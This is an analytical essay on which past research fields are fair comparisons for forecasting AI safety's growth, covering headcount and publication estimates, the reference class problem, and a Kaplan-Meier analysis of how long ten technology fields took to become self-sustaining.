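# Which past fields are a fair comparison for the growth of AI safety?

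## What is being compared, and how fast has AI safety grown?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The harm might come from AI systems that pursue goals their developers never intended, from people who misuse these systems, or from humans losing control of them. Technical researchers study how models work internally, train them to behave as people want, and test them for dangerous abilities. Other people in the field draft rules, advise governments or campaign. In the early 2000s only a handful of people did this work, mostly outside universities. The field now has institutes, government bodies, university groups, and teams inside the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models.

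Some of this expansion came from field-building, which is work meant to enlarge a field rather than answer its questions. Examples include fellowships for newcomers, conferences, new research centres and grants. People who plan or fund such work often estimate how fast AI safety can grow by comparing it to an earlier field. Bioethics became a profession with its own departments and hospital committees. Molecular nanotechnology, the plan to build machines atom by atom that Eric Drexler promoted in the 1980s, never became the research field he hoped for. Someone who picks bioethics as the comparator field will therefore expect a very different future for AI safety than someone who picks nanotechnology.

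### Predicting from similar cases

For this kind of reasoning, forecasters distinguish between an inside view and an outside view. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* explains the difference with a team that has to design an academic curriculum and wants to know how long the job will take. The team takes the inside view if it bases its estimate on the curriculum and the people designing it, including how much they have finished, how quickly they work, and what is still missing. It takes the outside view if it sets these details aside and looks at how long earlier teams took to design similar curricula.

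The earlier teams are the reference class, the set of past cases used to make the prediction. If four of ten earlier teams gave up and the other six took between seven and ten years, the base rate for finishing is 60%, and the base rate for finishing within two years is zero. These rates don't depend on how well the present team's first chapters are going.

Someone still has to choose the ten teams, though, and volunteers would give a different base rate from professional publishers. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such sets the reference class problem. It is worse for research fields, because there are fewer fields than curricula and they differ in more ways. The curriculum team also agrees that it is forecasting a finishing date, while people who ask how fast a field will grow may have any of several outcomes in mind.

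### Five things that "growth" can mean

Headcount is the number of people who work in the field, usually measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs). Two people working half time count as one FTE.

Publications are the field's papers, counted either as a total or as a share of all papers in a wider discipline. The share is useful when the wider discipline is also growing, as machine learning is.

A field becomes self-sustaining when it can attract money and people without relying on a small group of funders or workers. Even a field with a thousand workers is not self-sustaining if a single donor pays most of them.

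The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used the term "normal science" for routine work within an agreed framework. Researchers doing this work agree on the open problems, the methods and what counts as a solution. A field without such agreement is pre-paradigmatic.

People often confuse all four with a fifth outcome, solving the problem in time. For AI safety, this would mean having methods that work and getting developers to use them before anyone builds a system dangerous enough to need them. The deadline depends on how fast AI advances, which the safety field mostly does not control.

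Headcount is a poor guide to whether a field solves its problem. Newton worked out universal gravitation more or less alone, while the Apollo programme needed something like 400,000 people. Success can also make a field's size harder to measure. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history built from 323 documented events between 2005 and June 2026, follows reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that safety researchers helped to develop and that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Preprints on the method went from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, by which time it was standard practice in machine learning and no longer a safety topic. Counting all 1,777 as safety papers would greatly overstate the field's size, but excluding them would leave out one of its most widely adopted results.

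The outcomes also require different evidence from past fields. Headcounts and papers give growth rates, while for self-sustenance and normal science the useful figure is the number of years a field took to reach them from its beginning.

### Counting the people

The most widely cited headcount comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025. In 2022 he had estimated about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety and 100 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. For 2025 he estimates about 600 and 500, which raises the total from about 400 to about 1,100.

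He searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated the staff of each. The technical list has 70 organisations, of which 67 were still active in 2025, with 604 FTEs between them. The non-technical list has 49 organisations and 500 FTEs. He plotted the totals for each year since 2010 and fitted curves to them. An exponential curve with growth of 21% a year was the best fit for technical FTEs.

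His two technical estimates give a slightly higher rate. They double from 300 to 600 in three years, which is growth of about 26% a year. For the whole field, the rise from 400 to 1,100 is about 40% a year.

Some of that increase probably comes from better counting, because the 2025 spreadsheet includes organisations that the 2022 estimate left out. The fitted curve also assumes that every organisation has had its 2025 staff numbers since it began. Adding up McAleese's table on that basis gives 386 technical FTEs in 2022, rather than his original 300, and growth from 386 to 604 is 16% a year. But this method overstates the 2022 total and so understates growth, since it counts 40 safety staff at Anthropic from the year it started. The true rate for these organisations is probably between 16% and 26%, and the fitted 21% is a fair summary of it.

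Whether growth is exponential or linear matters more than a few percentage points in the growth rate. If technical headcount grew at 21% a year, it would pass 4,000 by 2035. If the field instead kept adding about 100 technical staff a year, as it did between the two estimates, it would reach roughly 1,600. McAleese found that a straight line fits non-technical headcount well, with growth averaging about 30% a year. A few years of data from a small field are weak evidence of which pattern will hold. McAleese's 2022 model forecast 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below the number he later found.

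A commenter who works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley raised a more basic objection, that the method measures staff at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It misses academics who work on safety under another label and, he thought, many Chinese groups. He would also have put CHAI itself at 18 FTEs rather than the 10 on the list. McAleese agreed that he was using these staff as a proxy for the field. The list also has errors in the other direction. A commenter from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which is listed at 25, guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The 2022 baseline had the same problem on a smaller scale. Commenters on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, the post that contained it, argued over whether particular institutes had two relevant people or five.

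This objection is serious for the size of the field. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from a career advice organisation, calls 1,100 a possible undercount and estimates that "a few thousand people" now work on major AI risks. The objection matters less for the growth rate, because missing half the field every year would leave the rate unchanged. The rate would be too low only if the uncounted group grew faster than the counted one, which may well be happening. In a comment under *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese said he suspected that academic safety work had grown faster than the new organisations. Another of his figures supports this. The number of researchers who listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025, or nearly 90% a year. However, listing an interest is easy and doesn't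 show how much time someone spends on the subject.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable headcount for 2026. Extending the fitted curve by a year gives about 730 technical FTEs, but this projection relies on the old data.

### Counting the papers

Publications have grown much faster. Three conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, publish much of the most prominent work in machine learning. For a 2026 classification, a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers they accepted from 2019 onwards. The number classified as safety papers rose from 9 in 2019, or 0.3% of the total, to 744 in 2025, or 6.1%. The 2026 figures cover only ICLR and ICML, but include 999 safety papers, or 8.3% of the papers at those two conferences.

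The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 744 in 2025, an average increase of 109% a year. Part of this growth came from the conferences' own expansion, since they accepted 4.5 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. Safety's share of accepted papers rose about 18-fold, or 62% a year. Growth was also uneven, with the count rising from 26 to 31 between 2020 and 2021 and from 101 to 370 between 2023 and 2024. The average growth rate is sensitive to the small starting count. If the classifier had found 18 papers in 2019 instead of 9, the rate would be 86% a year.

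A larger count shows nearly the same growth. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They found 34 safety papers in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, slightly more than doubling each year on average. The two projects used models from the same family to read many of the same papers, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. But Silva and Oduro also checked samples with a model from a different developer. After weighting to the full set, it agreed with their model in 98% of cases on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research at the first screening.

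Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers at the three big conferences rose from 48 to 744, while technical staff at safety organisations only doubled, from about 300 FTEs to 600. That is a change from one paper for every six people to more than one paper each. It is hard to believe that the same kind of researcher became nearly eight times as productive. For computer science as a whole, *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) found that growth in the number of active authors accounts for nearly all the long-run growth in papers, with only a modest rise in output per author between 2022 and 2025. If safety resembles the rest of computer science, most of the new papers come from new authors, many of whom work outside the organisations on McAleese's list.

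Counting authors would give another headcount. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) lists 20,690 authors across the 6,442 papers it collected on AI safety and AI ethics. That total covers two fields, and a student who helped with one paper counts as much as someone who has worked on nothing else for a decade. Still, it shows how far apart two honest counts of "people in the field" can be.

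The definition of a safety paper matters at least as much. Silva and Oduro count only work on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems, a narrow definition modelled on the frontier labs' own safety policies. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva and Oduro put only 27% in their own safety class and most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning.

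The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* counts any research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with minimal side effects. This includes work on robustness to bad data, explainability and unwanted bias, but excludes most work on privacy. On this definition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023 and growth of 312% over the period, or 33% a year. Safety made up only about 2% of AI research. In ETO's later *AI safety* data, articles with an American author rose by 66% from 2019 to 2024, or 11% a year, and those with a Chinese author rose by 365%, or 36% a year.

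| What is counted | Period | Change | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff of safety organisations (McAleese) | 2022–2025 | 300 to 600 | 26% |
| All staff of safety organisations (McAleese) | 2022–2025 | 400 to 1,100 | 40% |
| Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2025 | 9 to 744 | 109% |
| Safety's share of papers at those three | 2019–2025 | 0.3% to 6.1% | 62% |
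| Safety papers at ten conferences (Silva and Oduro) | 2020–2025 | 34 to 1,282 | 107% |
| Safety articles, broad definition (ETO) | 2018–2023 | up 312% | 33% |
| The same, with an American author (ETO) | 2019–2024 | up 66% | 11% |

We need to choose which outcome to compare before choosing a past field to compare with AI safety. If a past field's membership grew by 50% a year, it would look fast next to AI safety's staff and slow next to its conference papers, but only the comparison with staff uses similar measures, since both count people. Even two paper counts may not match if one comes from a few selective conferences and the other from every journal in a library catalogue.

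A rise in papers is also weak evidence about the fifth outcome. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro confirmed, 72% are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) or alignment training. Only 28 deal with AI control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk. That number understates the work on those topics, because much of it appears in company reports and blog posts, which a conference count leaves out. Still, the 38-fold rise in papers since 2020 doesn't show that work on catastrophe has grown 38-fold.

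### When did the field begin?

A waiting time is measured from a starting date, and AI safety has several possible ones. The oldest organisation in McAleese's table is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that he dates to 2000. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* begins in 2005, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford, and also dates MIRI's founding to that year. MIRI at first aimed to speed up the development of advanced AI and turned to the dangers around 2005, which may explain the discrepancy.

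There is a good case for a later date. The *Genealogy* records five events between 2005 and 2012 and 27 between 2013 and 2016, which it calls the founding phase, though it warns that these counts partly reflect how thoroughly each period was searched. In January 2015 a conference in Puerto Rico produced an open letter and brought in the field's first big donor. McAleese's table gives 2016 as the founding year of five technical groups: OpenAI, CHAI, Truthful AI and the research groups of Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger. By his method, they account for 52 of the 108 technical FTEs for that year. Before 2016 a sceptic could fairly have described AI safety as a few institutes with a shared worry, but afterwards several university groups and a company were working on it.

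The choice of start year makes little difference to the growth rate. Based on McAleese's table, technical headcount grew by about 18% a year from 2000 to 2025 and about 21% a year from 2016 to 2025. Both rates are probably too low because his method overstates headcount in the early years.

The choice of start date matters a great deal for waiting times. If a past field took 20 years to become self-sustaining, an AI safety field that began in 2000 should have reached that point in 2020 and is late, while one that began in 2016 has until 2036. Either start date is reasonable, as long as the same criterion is used for both fields. If the past field is counted from when several universities had groups working on it, AI safety should be counted from around 2016 and is about ten years old. If the past field is counted from its first organisation of any kind, AI safety is about 26.

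## What makes a feature worth matching?

Even after choosing an outcome and a starting date, we still face the reference class problem, because every case belongs to many classes with different base rates. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, illustrates this with Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not, so if we know only that Nixon belonged to both groups, it is unclear whether we should expect him to be a pacifist.

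AI safety raises the same question. It began mostly outside universities, and much of it studies products that private companies own. If most fields that began outside universities stayed small, but most fields that studied a commercial product grew quickly, which group should we compare it with?

Several of the proposed answers come from law, where the choice of class can affect a prison sentence. In December 1991 Charles Shonubi arrived at New York's JFK airport with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and the sentencing guidelines required an estimate of the total amount. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, describes how the court first multiplied 427.7 by eight, which amounts to using a class with Shonubi as its only member. That estimate was rejected for lack of "specific evidence". The next estimate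 used 117 Nigerian smugglers whom officers had caught at JFK between Shonubi's first and last trips. The class could also have been every smuggler at JFK, or Nigerian smugglers at every airport. It could even have been toll collectors, since Shonubi worked as one on the George Washington Bridge, though that class would presumably have given a much lower estimate.

### Narrow, reliable and relevant

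Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named the problem, proposed in 1949 that we use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Often a class can't be both very narrow and large enough for very reliable statistics. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, give the example of forecasting a new book's sales. The author's previous books are the most natural comparison, but there may be few of them, and the new one could easily sell better or worse than any of them. Hardcover novels in general provide plenty of data but are too varied. Books on the same topic may be the best compromise.

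Narrowness is also less clear than it sounds. Men who weigh more than 80 kilograms are a narrower class than men, and so are men with dark hair, but neither of these classes is narrower than the other. If we keep adding details, we end up with Shonubi alone. This happens quickly with research fields. If we had 40 past fields and each yes-or-no feature halved the class, four features would leave two or three fields.

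In 1971 another philosopher, Wesley Salmon, argued that we should divide a class only by features that are relevant to the prediction. Take A to be the class of past research fields, B the outcome that a field becomes self-sustaining within 20 years, and C some further feature. Then C is relevant if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

A feature is relevant if fields with it succeed at a different rate from fields in general. If half of all fields succeeded, and so did half of those that held their first conference in spring, the season is irrelevant. Dividing the fields by season would throw away part of the evidence for no gain. Salmon advised dividing by every feature that we know to be relevant and by nothing else. The same idea works for quantities, such as grams of heroin or numbers of staff, if we ask whether the feature changes the predicted value.

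This definition assumes that we know the true probabilities. In practice we have a small sample, in which almost any feature will appear to make some difference by luck. If 11 of 20 fields with spring conferences succeeded and 9 of 20 without them did, most people would put the difference down to chance. A split of 13 against 7 would be harder to judge.

### A penalty for extra features

Cheng, a law professor, argues in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (2009) that statisticians already have tools for choosing a reference class. Suppose we want to predict students' grades from the hours they study. A straight line fits the data fairly well, and a curve with several bends fits more closely. But some of the bends follow random noise, so the curve does worse on the next group of students. Statisticians call this overfitting. Cheng thinks that a reference class with too many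 conditions is overfitted in the same way, and that one that is too broad is like a line too simple to follow the real pattern.

Statisticians choose between such models with criteria that reward fit and penalise complexity. One that Cheng recommends is the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L

Here p is the number of quantities we estimate from the data, and L is the likelihood, the probability of the observed outcomes under the fitted model. A lower total is better. Each extra estimate adds 2 to the total, so it is worth including only if it raises ln L by more than 1.

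In an invented example, 10 of 20 past fields became self-sustaining within 20 years. We could treat all 20 as one class, or divide them by whether any university offered a degree in the subject by the field's tenth year. We could then divide them again by whether the first conference took place in spring or autumn.

| How we divide the 20 fields | Successes in each class | p | ln L | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
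| Not at all | 10 of 20 | 1 | −13.86 | 29.7 |
| By degree | 8 of 10 with a degree; 2 of 10 without | 2 | −10.01 | 24.0 |
| By degree and season | With a degree: 5 of 5 in spring, 3 of 5 in autumn. Without: 1 of 5 in each | 4 | −8.37 | 24.7 |

Dividing the fields by whether they had a degree lowers the AIC by almost 6, so it is worth doing. Dividing them again by the season of their conference raises the AIC, so we should ignore the season, even though the fit improves and fields with a degree and a spring conference have a perfect record.

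The margin is small, though. If the two successful fields without a degree had both held their first conference in spring, rather than one in each season, the AIC for the four classes would be 21.5, and by this criterion we would have to accept that the season matters. Even in large samples, an irrelevant feature that adds two estimates passes this test about one time in seven. Someone who tries ten irrelevant features should expect at least one to look useful.

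Under Cheng's method, each side proposes a class and the court decides which of the two is better. He doesn't promise that this will find the right class, because nobody knows how to identify the single best model of anything. He also argues that common sense isn't enough to make the choice. Lawyers know that a jury would laugh at a class such as women who own blue handbags and like sushi, so they propose classes that are plausible but conflict. People who argue about AI safety's growth do much the same, but they have nothing like the hundreds of sales that a court valuing a house may have to test the two proposals on.

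### Relevance without much data

In his reply to Cheng, Franklin thinks that a simpler branch of statistics, feature selection, gets closer to the problem. Feature selection means finding the useful columns in a large table of data. A feature is relevant if it correlates with the outcome. The number of bathrooms in a house is relevant to its price, and the colour of a traffic light is relevant to whether it is safe to drive, but the colour of the car in front is not. A relevant feature can still be redundant if another feature provides the same information. The ideal reference class is the set of cases that share all the relevant features.

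Franklin says we can learn that a feature is relevant by measuring its correlation with the outcome or by relying on what we already know about the subject. For example, we can tell without a regression that Shonubi's trade in heroin mattered more than his job on the bridge. Such prior knowledge can be wrong, so Franklin wants experts or opposing lawyers to challenge it like any other evidence.

Sometimes the ideal class is too small to use, or empty. Franklin borrows a 1957 example in which Jones is a Texan and a philosopher. Suppose 99% of Texans are millionaires and 1% of philosophers are, and we have no figures for Texan philosophers. Franklin calls this problem unsolved. If the two rates were similar, it would hardly matter which we used, but he thinks that when they conflict this badly, any way of combining them is unreliable. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*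 is more hopeful, arguing that we can often draw a reasonable conclusion from two overlapping classes without data on the overlap. That would help with AI safety, because there may be no past field that shares all its important features.

He also has doubts about AIC. A preference for simple models makes sense in physics, where simple laws are often true, but it is harder to defend for something as complicated as an economy. One alternative is cross-validation, in which we leave out a case, predict it from the others and see how close we get. This is easy to try with research fields. If a reference class can't predict how bioethics grew from the other fields in it, we have little reason to trust it on AI safety.

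Buchholz's objection applies to both Cheng and Franklin. When many features are relevant and there are few cases, a model that includes them all will overfit, and a model simple enough to avoid overfitting will leave out features that matter. He argues that deep neural networks can avoid this problem in some settings, because they often predict well even after fitting their training data perfectly. But those settings have many observations as well as many features, and the history of science has few observations.

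### Can better statistics remove the problem?

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) suggests that the problem shrinks when we make many predictions at once. In its opening example, an insurer wants to know whether a customer called Alice will die within a year. Alice belongs to many classes, and the insurer cannot measure her individual probability, but it can check whether a model's average prediction for a large class matches the share of that class who die. A model is multicalibrated if it passes this check, within some small margin, for every class in a chosen collection.

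Suppose the insurer has two models that both pass but disagree about many customers. Take 1,000 customers for whom the first model predicts a higher risk than the second, say 10% on average against 4%. However many of them die, at least one model must be wrong by 3 percentage points or more for this group. The insurer corrects that model, looks for another group on which the two disagree, and repeats. Each correction reduces the model's average squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so the process must end, leaving two models that rarely disagree by much. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) contains the technical version of this argument.

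According to Roth and Tolbert, the method needs up to about 34,000 data points for two reasonably good models to agree within 5 percentage points on 95% of people, and there have not been that many research fields. They also accept that the original problem remains for a single prediction, and forecasting the growth of AI safety means making a single prediction.

Even with enough data, calibration may not remove the need to choose a reference class. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues this about risk scores for individuals. If we had a general method for finding each person's correct class, we could look up that class's rate and wouldn't need to calibrate scores within groups. Without such a method, we still don't know what a calibrated score means for one person.

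Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, denies that there is a problem. In his view, an event has no single true probability that the right class would reveal. Every probability comes from a method of prediction, and we should choose a method that we expect to get the totals right on the sets of events we care about. He seems right about the goal, which is another reason to settle on an outcome before choosing the past fields. But he also says it is too much to hope that the totals will come out right when we make only a few predictions with high stakes, as anyone forecasting AI safety does.

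### A test for structural features

With so few cases, a forecaster has to rely heavily on the prior knowledge that Franklin describes, and needs some discipline in using it. A structural feature belongs in the definition of the class if it meets three conditions:

1. It changes the outcome of interest.
2. Someone can state the mechanism by which it does so.
3. Someone can judge whether a field has it without knowing how the field turned out.

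The requirement that the feature change the outcome is Salmon's idea of relevance. We also require a mechanism because small samples produce many accidental correlations. For example, the season of a field's first conference might pass AIC, but it is hard to think of why spring conferences would produce self-sustaining fields. Critics can also check a stated mechanism, since it usually has other consequences that we can look for in the historical record.

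We need to be able to judge a feature early in a field's life because we don't yet know how AI safety will turn out. Judging it early also helps keep hindsight from distorting our view of past fields. A historian who knows that a field collapsed can easily see poor leadership in its early years, and any correlation they then find between leadership and success will be partly a result of that bias.

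If the outcome is the number of technical staff, one feature to compare is whether a field's researchers need permission from industry to do their work. If a few companies own what the researchers study and can refuse access, they can limit how many outsiders do experiments on it. We can also judge this feature early, by finding out who owned the equipment or data in, say, the field's fifth year and what outsiders had to do to use them. It is harder to establish that the feature changes headcount, because a company that refuses outsiders might hire its own researchers instead, and the total could stay the same. Still, prior knowledge gives us good reason to expect an effect, so the feature counts as worth matching until evidence from past fields shows otherwise. It might not be worth matching for a different outcome, such as the number of philosophy papers about the companies' products, since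 nobody needs permission to write those.

The soundness of a field's founding idea fails as a feature to match, because we may judge it partly by whether the field grew. Soundness plausibly affects growth, since sound ideas produce results, and results attract people and money. But many people would call Drexler's idea of molecular nanotechnology unsound partly because no large field grew up around it. If it had received steady funding and produced a few working devices, the same idea might now look farsighted. We also can't score AI safety on this feature without first settling most of what its supporters and critics disagree about. A replacement that might pass is something people could observe at the time, such as the share of specialists in neighbouring disciplines who thought the idea workable in the field's tenth year.

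A set of features can be too large even if each one passes. If the fields that need industry's permission are nearly always the ones that industry pays for, then Franklin's point about redundancy applies, and matching on both features shrinks the class without adding much information. Success rates from small classes are also imprecise. In the invented example, 8 of the 10 fields with a degree succeeded, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 94% for the true success rate.

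Details that we don't use to define the class can still affect the forecast. Kahneman and Tversky recommend starting from the class average and moving towards our impression of the particular case only as far as such impressions have proved reliable. Suppose similar fields took 20 years on average to become self-sustaining, and our impression is that AI safety should take 10. We would forecast 20 years if our impressions are worthless, and 15 if they are halfway between worthless and perfectly reliable. Kahneman and Tversky also suggest predicting a different quantity when the cases look too different to compare. Development projects in different technologies have very different costs, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets may be comparable. Similarly, annual growth rates may work better than staff numbers for comparing research fields.

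### When a reference class is only an analogy

A reference class can use good features and still match the new case poorly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has proposed that the new case must not differ from the past cases more than they differ from each other. If it does, he says, we are making an analogy and should not call it the outside view. The experiments in which the outside view did well involved tasks like predicting when people would finish their Christmas shopping from when they finished in earlier years. They did not involve someone picking five historical events with the same result and claiming that a sixth belonged with them.

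Suppose we score research fields on four yes-or-no features, and no two fields in our class differ on more than one. If AI safety differs from each of them on three, it fails the condition. The result depends on which features we score, so we still need the test for individual features. For example, bioethics and AI safety look very similar if we count only that both grew out of worry about a new technology.

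The condition may be too strict. One critic replied that even treating this year's Christmas shopping as a draw from the same distribution as last year's is a judgement, so reference classes and analogies differ only in degree. In an earlier argument, someone gave Yudkowsky an example of the outside view working over a long period. People have repeatedly feared that a shortage of coal, food or oil was about to end economic growth, but anyone who ignored the details and looked at other 20-year periods since 1800 would have correctly predicted growth of 2 or 3% a year. Yudkowsky answered with nuclear weapons, powered flight and the Internet, which people who relied on the past tended to say would never happen because nothing like them had happened before. Both sets of examples are selective, and Yudkowsky calls the habit of answering one convenient class with another "reference class tennis".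 But the growth forecast used many periods of the same economy, which makes it much closer to the Christmas shopping example than a comparison with a handful of research fields is.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was less strict. In a 2023 interview with Walker, *Daniel Kahneman — Dyads, And Other Mysteries*, he said that a film by an established director might belong with the director's other films or with films of the same genre, and that there is no single right answer. He advised trying more than one class, and thought the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg would say the same. If the classes give similar forecasts, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, we need to think more. This is sensible, but agreement is weaker evidence when the classes overlap. Three classes of ten fields each that share seven fields will usually give similar base rates, whether or not any of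 them suits AI safety.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has argued that people should stop using the term "outside view". It originally meant reference class forecasting, but he had heard people use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several models, and even the feeling that an idea is too weird to be true. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He thought some of the other methods were good, but objected that the shared name gives them all the reputation that reference class forecasting earned in experiments. He wanted people to name the method they were using, and to say "analogy" when the sample is small or the similarity loose. Yudkowsky doubted that this would help, since people could start calling their analogies reference classes. Another commenter thought that speakers usually make their method clear enough, and that saying "an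 outside view" instead of "the outside view" would be enough, as a reminder that there are others.

Kokotajlo's distinction matters for AI safety because so many of the comparisons involve only one field. Someone who expects AI safety to grow as bioethics did, or to develop as nanotechnology did, has a sample of one. Such a comparison can show that an outcome is possible and suggest a mechanism to look for, but it can't give a base rate.

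## How long have past fields taken to become self-sustaining?

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment tried to get a base rate by judging ten academic fields, each of which set out to develop a technology, using the same criteria. They asked when each field began and when, if ever, it became self-sustaining. They could find no earlier study of exactly that question.

A field was judged self-sustaining, or "established", if it had steady funding from a variety of sources, many research groups that kept applying for that funding, and researchers who agreed on the main problems. Such agreement is close to what Kuhn meant by normal science, and a field without it would fail the test even if it had plenty of money.

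### Dating the ten fields

A field's origin year is the year someone first deliberately worked on the technology. Having the idea doesn't count. For DNA nanotechnology, which builds tiny structures out of DNA, Snodin chose 1982, when Ned Seeman published a paper on DNA lattices. He counted the field as established from 2001, 19 years later.

Most of the information came from Wikipedia and web searches, which often led the pair to skim papers or books. They spent 10 to 20 hours on most fields, and 5 or 6 on two that they already knew well. Snodin and Kinniment, in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, give their reasons for each establishment year:

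| Field | Established | Main reason for choosing that year |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1955 | Several countries admitted that they had fusion reactor programmes |
| AI | 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop brought researchers together and settled the field's aims |
| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | Scientists made the first fully solid lithium batteries |
| Quantum computing | 1996 | The US government announced its interest |
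| Genetic circuits | 2000 | *Nature* published two papers on working circuits in the same issue |
| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | The US National Nanotechnology Initiative began, and several groups were at work |
| RNA vaccines | 2005 | Researchers found how to avoid the extreme inflammation that injected mRNA caused |
| Clean meat (grown from cells) | 2013 | A public event unveiled a prototype burger |

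They judged that the other two fields had never become self-sustaining. One is atomically precise manufacturing, the goal of Drexler's molecular nanotechnology. The other is Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), a programme to repair the damage ageing does to the body.

These are sensible choices, but the events are very different in kind, including a workshop for AI, government involvement for quantum computing, and a hamburger for clean meat. Kinniment was unsure about fusion, and 1955 is roughly halfway between a false report of success in 1951 and the declassification of the research in 1958. An error of three years either way would hardly matter for a field that took 26 years, but it would matter a lot for genetic circuits, which took only five.

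### From ten fields to a waiting time

The eight established fields took 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years. Genetic circuits were the quickest and clean meat the slowest. The median is 18 years and the mean is 23.5.

Both figures leave out the two fields that had not yet become self-sustaining, one after 31 years and the other after 40. These cases are censored, meaning we know only a minimum time for each. Ignoring them makes the typical time look too short, because slow fields are more likely to be unfinished when someone collects the data. Counting them as 31 and 40 years would also be wrong, since neither field had become self-sustaining by then.

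Snodin dealt with this by using the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which is common in medical trials, where some patients are still alive when the trial ends. Each time a field becomes established, we take the fields that were unestablished just before then and calculate what fraction remain so. Multiplying these fractions together gives the share of fields still unestablished.

| Years since origin | Fields still waiting just before | Newly established | Share still waiting afterwards |
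|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 0.9 |
| 16 | 9 | 2 | 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.7 |
| 17 | 7 | 1 | 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6 |
| 19 | 6 | 1 | 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5 |
| 26 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 × 3/5 = 0.3 |
| 63 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 × 0/1 = 0 |

The censored fields drop out at 31 and 40 years, which leaves the share of fields not yet established unchanged at 0.3. By year 63 only clean meat remains, so the share falls from 0.3 to zero when it becomes established.

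The mean waiting time is the area under this curve, which we get by multiplying each share by the number of years it lasted:

(5 × 1) + (11 × 0.9) + (1 × 0.7) + (2 × 0.6) + (7 × 0.5) + (37 × 0.3) = 31.4 years

Including the two censored fields raises the mean from 23.5 years to 31.4. More than a third of that, 11.1 years, comes from the long gap between years 26 and 63. In effect, the method counts both unfinished fields as taking exactly as long as clean meat did, since averaging the eight known times with two more 63s also gives 31.4. Any censoring times between 26 and 63 would give the same mean, so the years that have passed since the study don't change it.

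Without clean meat, the seven established fields took a mean of 17.9 years and a median of 17 to become established. The Kaplan-Meier mean can no longer be calculated, because the two censored fields now have the longest times in the data and the curve never reaches zero. If we stop counting at 40 years, the average wait is 22.8 years. The Kaplan-Meier median, the point at which half the fields have become established, is 19 years with or without clean meat. That median is the best single number to take from this study.

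Clean meat's 63 years also depend on when we start counting. A commenter on Snodin's report suspected that the pair had dated clean meat from the first suggestion of the idea and genetic circuits from some later point, which could explain why clean meat was the slowest field and genetic circuits the quickest. Snodin replied that they believed Willem van Eelen was already working on clean meat in the 1950s, whereas they knew of nobody working on genetic circuits until much later. That is consistent with their definition. But if we started with the 2005 roadmap for making clean meat on a large scale, the field would have taken eight years and would be the second quickest of the eight fields.

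To get a rough idea of how well these times predict one another, we cross-validated them by forecasting each established field's time from the median of the other seven. The forecasts were within three years for four fields, but missed two others by nine years, genetic circuits by 14 and clean meat by 46. These errors are respectable for most of the fields, but the test only includes fields that we already know succeeded.

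### The missing failures

Eight of the ten fields succeeded, but this doesn't show how often fields succeed in general, because of how the ten were chosen. Snodin and Kinniment preferred large, well-defined fields, partly because data on them were easier to find. They had trouble finding fields that made some progress and then stalled, and they knew of the two they included through effective altruist, rationalist and futurist circles. Snodin therefore advises reading the results as facts about these ten fields and thinking carefully about whether they apply to others.

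If the pair had found five more fields that were still unestablished after 40 years, only 7 of the 15 fields would have become established by year 26, and the median would rise from 19 years to more than 40. The original ten aren't a random sample, but even if they were, 7 out of 10 established by year 26 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 89%.

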